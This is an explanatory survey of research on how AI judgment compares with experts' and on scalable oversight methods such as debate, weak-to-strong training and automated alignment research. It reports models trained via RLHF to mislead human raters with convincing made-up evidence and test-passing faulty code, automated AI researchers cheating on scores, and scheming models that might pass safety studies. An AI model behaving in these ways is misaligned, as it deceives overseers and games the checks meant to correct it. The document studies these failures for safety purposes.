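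Those experiments used models from 2025. By August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues had expanded LMCA to 1,461 critiques and tested newer models (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the team estimates that even an ideal rater would score only about 85. If the noise is unrelated to quality, about 72 percent of the variation in expert ratings (0.85 squared) reflects the quality of the critiques, and the rest is noise or personal opinion, which no model should have to reproduce.

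The best models were still well below 85, so the gap in skill is real. But it may not last. Extrapolating from past scores, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will start to approach the limit in about a year.

The same team also wrote 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and expects a model that always chose correctly to score 100 or very close to it. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent correctly. This shows that models can do very well on a philosophical subject when the questions have definite answers, although choosing an answer and judging someone else's critique may be different skills.

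Longer reasoning made little difference for the 2025 models. Cooper and colleagues measured how badly models misordered critiques, with random guessing giving an error of 0.173. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes within the margin of error. The team's best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

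### Designing a study and choosing its question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested two parts of planning research in political science. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisers. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

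AI judges and PhD candidates in American politics compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. They decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

On design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new models beat Snyder's papers. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected. A typical example is a very close election, which small accidents can decide.

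The comparison favours the models in some ways. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of research have risen since. The models had also just read summaries of his work. Snyder had carried out his studies, while a model can propose a natural experiment that fails once someone collects the data, and a grader who reads only the proposal may not notice the problem. The result shows that models now write more convincing designs, but someone would have to run the studies to find out whether the designs work.

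The graders mostly preferred Snyder's choice of question, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which proposals had the better questions. Hall and Myers consider that models may not yet have learned what makes a question in political science important, or that "quality" may be too ill-defined to learn. They also suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it.

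Graders can prefer Snyder overall without agreeing with each other more often than chance would produce. Suppose each grader picks Snyder's question 70 percent of the time, whatever the pair, so that Snyder wins easily. Two graders would make the same choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, which is the agreement expected by chance at that rate. The graders would share a general preference for Snyder's questions but have no common view of which AI questions are better than others. More grades of the same kind would measure that preference more precisely but wouldn't help a developer choose between two AI questions.

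### Business decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among business professionals. For the study, 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Each question is set in a particular European market, and the answer may depend on local rules, such as the role of works councils in German companies. For each question, the expert who wrote it also listed five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

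Two experts graded every answer from six models without knowing which model had written it. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the task if it met at least 60 percent of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 across five general qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of the local market. For 33 of the questions, graders also received an answer by the expert who had written the question.

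| Source of the answers | Tasks solved | Checklist met | General quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 |

The experts were answering their own questions and had written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. This probably explains why they led Claude Fable 5 by 33 points on the checklist but by only 0.19 points on general quality.

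The questions were also designed to be hard for models. Authors rewrote each one, about 30 times on average, until a small AI model's answers missed at least 40 percent of the checklist. That removed the questions that models handle well. The models had to answer without tools or files.

Graders ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers 74 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a real gap because a ranking doesn't depend directly on the checklist, but the graders could still see it. A fairer comparison would include answers from other professionals who had never seen the checklist. The difference between 92 and 57 percent therefore overstates how much better experts are at this work, and the study can't show by how much.

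The graders often disagreed about individual answers. The reported rank correlation of 0.34 means that, ignoring ties, two experts ranked a pair of answers in the same order about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They agreed somewhat more on the checklist, at about 71 percent.

Averaged over many questions, however, their grades were stable. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders ranked the models in almost the same order, except that the harshest group did not clearly separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 questions would have been enough to establish the full ranking. So these experts share a standard, though each applies it very inconsistently. More grading helps here, unlike in the example of the 70 percent leaning.

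An AI judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, ordering pairs of answers the same way as an expert about 74 percent of the time. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as a side effect of the judge's scores, which exaggerated the differences between models. For general quality, it gave Claude Fable 5 an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72, compared with their 3.04.

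That explanation seems incomplete, because stretching a scale does not change the order of the answers on it. The judge may apply the common standard more consistently than any one person does. But some of its scores were misleading. On the checklist, experts put Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points, while the judge put the gap at 9.9. Correcting such errors takes expert grades, and the factor-of-two theorem limits how far a judge can reduce the number needed when it is no more accurate than the models it grades.

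### Everyday tasks at AI companies

Another comparison uses work inside AI companies instead of test questions written by experts. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. It measures the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter requirement than METR's usual 50 percent. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. Based on Naam's ratios, the length for real tasks is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In a fairer comparison, which uses estimates for the same models that the companies measured, the extrapolated lengths are still 33 and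 41 times the companies' figures.

Poor judgment is only one possible cause of failure. Real requests can be vague or depend on information that the model doesn't have, and some may be impossible. Naam also discusses this objection. If 15 percent of requests can't succeed, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to meet the 80 percent requirement. If more than 20 percent can't succeed, no model can meet it. The company data are good evidence that benchmark results overstate how reliably models do everyday work, but weaker evidence about how their judgment compares with an expert's.

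### Mistakes in the experts' answers

A question with a single right answer avoids disagreements about taste, but the expert who wrote the answer key may have made a mistake. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many fields, appears to contain many such mistakes. In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms.

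Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. The table shows how many of a model's apparent mistakes are really mistakes in the key, assuming that 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Model's true accuracy | Score according to the key | Apparent mistakes that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
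| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The errors in the answer key hardly matter for a weak model, but when a model is right 99 percent of the time, five out of six of its apparent mistakes are actually errors in the key. Training that model to match the key would make it worse.

Chemists and biologists can settle a dispute over a factual answer by checking the published research. There is no similar way to settle a dispute over how to rate a philosophical critique or a business plan, so a model with better judgment than the experts would at first seem to have worse judgment. Cooper already looks for her own errors by rechecking the ratings where she and the strongest AI raters differ most. This helps her spend her time on the most suspicious cases, but it can't reveal mistakes that the models share with her.

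## Human judgment in alignment when experts cannot check the work

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and people play two roles in it. They check whether an output is good, for example whether a proof holds or a program has a hidden flaw. They also decide what counts as good, such as how much risk an AI medical assistant should accept on a patient's behalf.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision. Four mainly make problems harder to detect: people's judgments are biased and depend on context, their attention is limited, they struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. The fifth is that people hold different and conflicting values, which affects what AI should be aligned to. Better tools could ease the first four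 but would not resolve these conflicts.

### Models that learn to persuade raters

People can fail to detect a model's errors long before the model knows more than they do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win human approval and measured whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the 35 raters had access to them and three minutes per question. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests.

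The training rewards stood in for human approval. For the story questions, one reward model learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and another from public votes on which of two chatbots had answered better. For the programs, raters wrote only two or three simple tests each, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before training | After | All ratings that were wrong, before training | After |
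|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Raters approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 points more often, although the answers were hardly ever more correct. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than guessing. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become careless. The trained models' answers had fewer contradictions, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. One trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27 percent of the task's full set, while the earlier model's program had failed the rater's first test but passed 58 percent of the full set.

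*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a re-analysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems with the training. The code had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, so in about 87 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. When the re-analysis gave both models the full story and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer model but the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance. The re-analysis covered only the second row of the table and did not repeat the study with human raters.

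*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the re-analysis, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for people with little time, who can't check a long article either, and that training software commonly cuts long texts.

Given the re-analysis, the experiment is poor evidence about well-run training. It is better evidence about training where experts can't check the work, because a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones can still favor persuasive ones. Even there the analogy is imperfect, since the model in the experiment didn't know the answer and a very capable model often would. Before any training with the faulty reward, raters under time pressure already accepted 30 to 47 percent of wrong answers, from models far weaker than those of 2026.

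### Debate between models

If one model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer, a second model could point out the flaw. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent only has to expose one false step.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time with a debate and 48 percent without one. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 percent.

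These judges could understand the text but did not have it. Genuine quotations would be less help to an expert who has trouble understanding a proof because it is built on unfamiliar concepts. In a wider test by Kenton and colleagues, also from 2024, debate beat a judge's unaided answers when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks.

The opponent seems to be essential. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a single model argued for a true or a false claim. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who started out unsure. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Few people were, since they gave only 21 percent of their first answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong.

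### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another proposal accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and relies on the stronger model to see past them. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, along with a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

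PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. A student that only copies its teacher has a PGR of 0. If the teacher gets 60 percent, the student 81 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has gained 21 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.7.

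A student can beat its teacher because random mistakes follow no pattern, so the simplest rule that fits the teacher's answers is often the correct one. But if the teacher always prefers confident answers, the student learns that preference too, because it is also a simple rule. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own full ability when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most similar to real alignment training.

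Developers also need correct answers to calculate the score, because they use them to measure both the ceiling and the student. They can therefore test the method only on work that somebody can check, and have to assume it works the same way elsewhere.

### Critiques and other help for human raters

A third approach keeps the human rater and has a model point out possible faults. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. For code with naturally occurring model errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with the model made this mistake less often than the model alone.

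AI assistance can also make people too trusting. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts. Raters relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three raters were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for a Claude Sonnet model. In one test, raters saw the model's three most likely answers, each with a short explanation, in random order. The table splits the results by whether the model's own answer was right.

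| Questions | Raters alone | Raters with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (65.3% of questions) | 76% | 84% |
| Model wrong (34.7%) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The overall score hardly changed, but the raters became much less useful for catching the model's errors. They would have corrected the model on 12.7 percent of all questions when working alone, but on only 7.1 percent when they saw its suggestions. On one set of questions about lying, when the model's first choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

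Although the raters were not experts, their unaided judgment had some value. Their mistakes were less correlated with the model's (0.41) than a second AI model's mistakes were (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78 percent of the time. No method the team tried came close to that. They tested 260 combinations of a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting that measure, and a pairing of people with a model. Even the best rule for choosing between people and AI in each combination was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

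An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that combining people with GPT-5-mini improved on the model alone by 0.4 points. The researchers also split questions into parts and gave people the parts on which the model was least confident. This helped with questions about facts and long texts but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

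### Making expert feedback go further

Sometimes experts can judge the work but not enough of it. Ye and Benton (2026) tried to get more out of each expert judgment by using written comments in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. A model trains against a grader about as capable as itself until it begins to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The expert then comments on a fresh batch of outputs, the grader learns from the comments, and training resumes.

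A stronger AI model served as the expert in two tests. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments in the other. The table shows the reduction in expert judgments and how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100 percent is the result of having the expert grade every output.

| Method | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
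|---|---|---|
| Grader without expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Comments used to write the grader's prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Grader trained on the comments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Improving the prompt did not help the stronger model, since its grader already did as well without comments. But training the grader on the comments worked very well for both models, which suggests that experts still matter as models improve. The written reasons were important too. In the story test, a grader that learned only from the expert's scores became easy to exploit within 200 training steps.

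Having the expert grade everything took on the order of 100,000 judgments. A tenfold reduction would leave 10,000, or about 830 hours at five minutes each, which would let a scarce group of specialists supervise much more work. But the expert in these tests was a model more capable than the one it supervised, and a model's judgments may be more consistent than a person's, so the results don't apply directly to human experts who can't follow the work.

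In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) address feedback that is wrong in a known way. During training, the prompt describes the kind of evaluator the model faces. Afterwards, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training, and they hope the model adapts to it.

In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's simple sums were right. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, while wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, so agreeing with the user sometimes earned more than correcting them. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9 percent of wrong sums. When the model was trained with accurate labels describing the evaluator and tested with a label for a strict one, the average fell to 21.6 percent, although three of the nine training runs failed to learn the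 behaviour.

In the other experiment, a model trained on politically slanted articles gave even-handed answers 49.8 percent of the time with ordinary training and 64.8 percent with accurate labels. The same model scored 82.0 percent before this training, so a developer who could leave out the slanted articles would do better. The method also depends on someone knowing how the evaluator is biased, and experts don't know that about errors they can't detect.

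### Should AI do alignment research?

None of these methods is ready for supervising models whose work experts can't judge, and developing better ones takes researchers' time. Some AI developers therefore plan to have AI systems do much of the research. The plan is controversial because people would then have to judge the AI systems' research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. The research has to produce an overall estimate of the risk that the next model secretly pursues goals of its own. Nobody can measure that risk directly by giving the model a chance to cause a disaster, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge what the results imply. They then have to combine many results that may share the same flaw.

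An invented example shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and it passes ten safety studies. A safe model always passes a study, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten studies share a wrong assumption that lets any model pass. A scheming model then has about a 10 percent chance of passing all ten, and the probability that this model is scheming is about 9 percent. Another hundred studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

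Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI researchers. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI researchers may also make errors that people don't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

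In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic, though he thinks failure is quite possible. He divides research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they check whether a number improves. In ordinary science, they can check whether an experiment supports a hypothesis and whether its predictions come true. To evaluate conceptual work, as in philosophy, people can do little except think more, and they have a much weaker record of judging it.

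Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is ordinary science, which developers could automate first. They could then use a huge amount of this automated research to improve debate, study how models behave beyond their training and detect scheming, which would help them evaluate conceptual alignment research. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they need it to automate other valuable research.

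Both sides agree that conceptual work is the hard part, but they differ on how much of it developers can postpone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a routine experiment involves judgments about what its results imply for a more capable model. If so, Carlsmith's first stage already depends on the kind of evaluation it is supposed to improve. But his plan can start with imperfect evaluation, as long as it is good enough for each stage to improve the next. There is little evidence on whether it is. Models are still worse than experts at rating philosophical arguments, but the gap has been closing.

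*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, raises a different objection, that the main barriers to alignment are structural and progress depends on building up institutions. It disputes some forecasts' assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months because more capable AI will speed up research. On this view, smarter AI researchers would not be enough, and even a reliable evaluation method would need organisations able to use it.

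### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

In 2026, researchers began testing how well AI systems do this work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results in a forum. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. After another five days, the AI researchers reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling was 90 percent, the student would score about 67 percent with the human researchers' result and 89 percent with the AI researchers' result.

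The best method transferred well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to programming, with 0.47. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some of the AI researchers also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the student choose it, which bypassed the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

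Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of problems. For each of ten known faults, including deception and flattery, teams of five AI researchers looked for training methods that reduced the fault in a small model. Their score on each test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that they had closed:

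share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

They had to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. The best methods also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers also proposed methods. The AI researchers beat the best human proposal every time, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI because it could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to revise it. More surprisingly, AI researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

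In the last test, which was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released model. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure, because it took just over 2,000 examples. But the test measured only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, and production training must address many others.

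These are strong results for the part of alignment research where a score can measure progress. People had already defined the faults, selected the tests and hidden some of the tests from the AI. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, and none of it affected the methods they reported. They also note that the AIs doing the research were not trying hard to avoid detection. If AI can supply as many ideas as anyone wants, the bottleneck is designing tests that are hard to cheat and that cover faults nobody has measured yet.

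### People as the source of human values

Better detection would not fill the second role, deciding what counts as good. According to one argument, developers will always need people for this, because people are by definition the source of information about human values. On this view, an action that nobody would endorse, even after careful thought, is not in line with human values. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that judgments about human intentions need to be based on what people say, particularly in unfamiliar situations.

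The definition is plausible, but it doesn't determine how much human time the job takes. In Constitutional AI, a short list of principles replaced a whole category of ratings. Checking a model's predictions of human verdicts also takes a limited amount of work. Suppose the model is right 95 percent of the time. Confirming that to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,800 human verdicts, whether the model goes on to make ten thousand predictions or ten billion. Developers would have to repeat the check as values change and new kinds of decisions come up, but that is far less work than judging every case.

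The definition also does not require these people to be experts. A physician knows more than a patient about what a treatment will do, but not about how the patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. The argument therefore supports consulting a wide range of people more than it supports predicting a lasting shortage of specialists.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted contractors' choices about as well as the contractors predicted each other's. A capable enough model might also predict a committee's decisions, in which case the committee would rarely have to meet. But people's verdicts depend on the wording of the question, what they have read and how long they think about it. A developer has to choose which of these verdicts the model should predict, and that choice is itself a judgment about values.

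Predicting verdicts also doesn't solve the problem of detection. Harris and colleagues describe a distinction from earlier alignment research between a model that reports what it knows and one that reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. The second model could predict every verdict correctly and still approve a faulty program, because the rater would have approved it. Developers want the verdict that people would give if they fully understood the work, but people can't provide training examples of that verdict for work that nobody can check.
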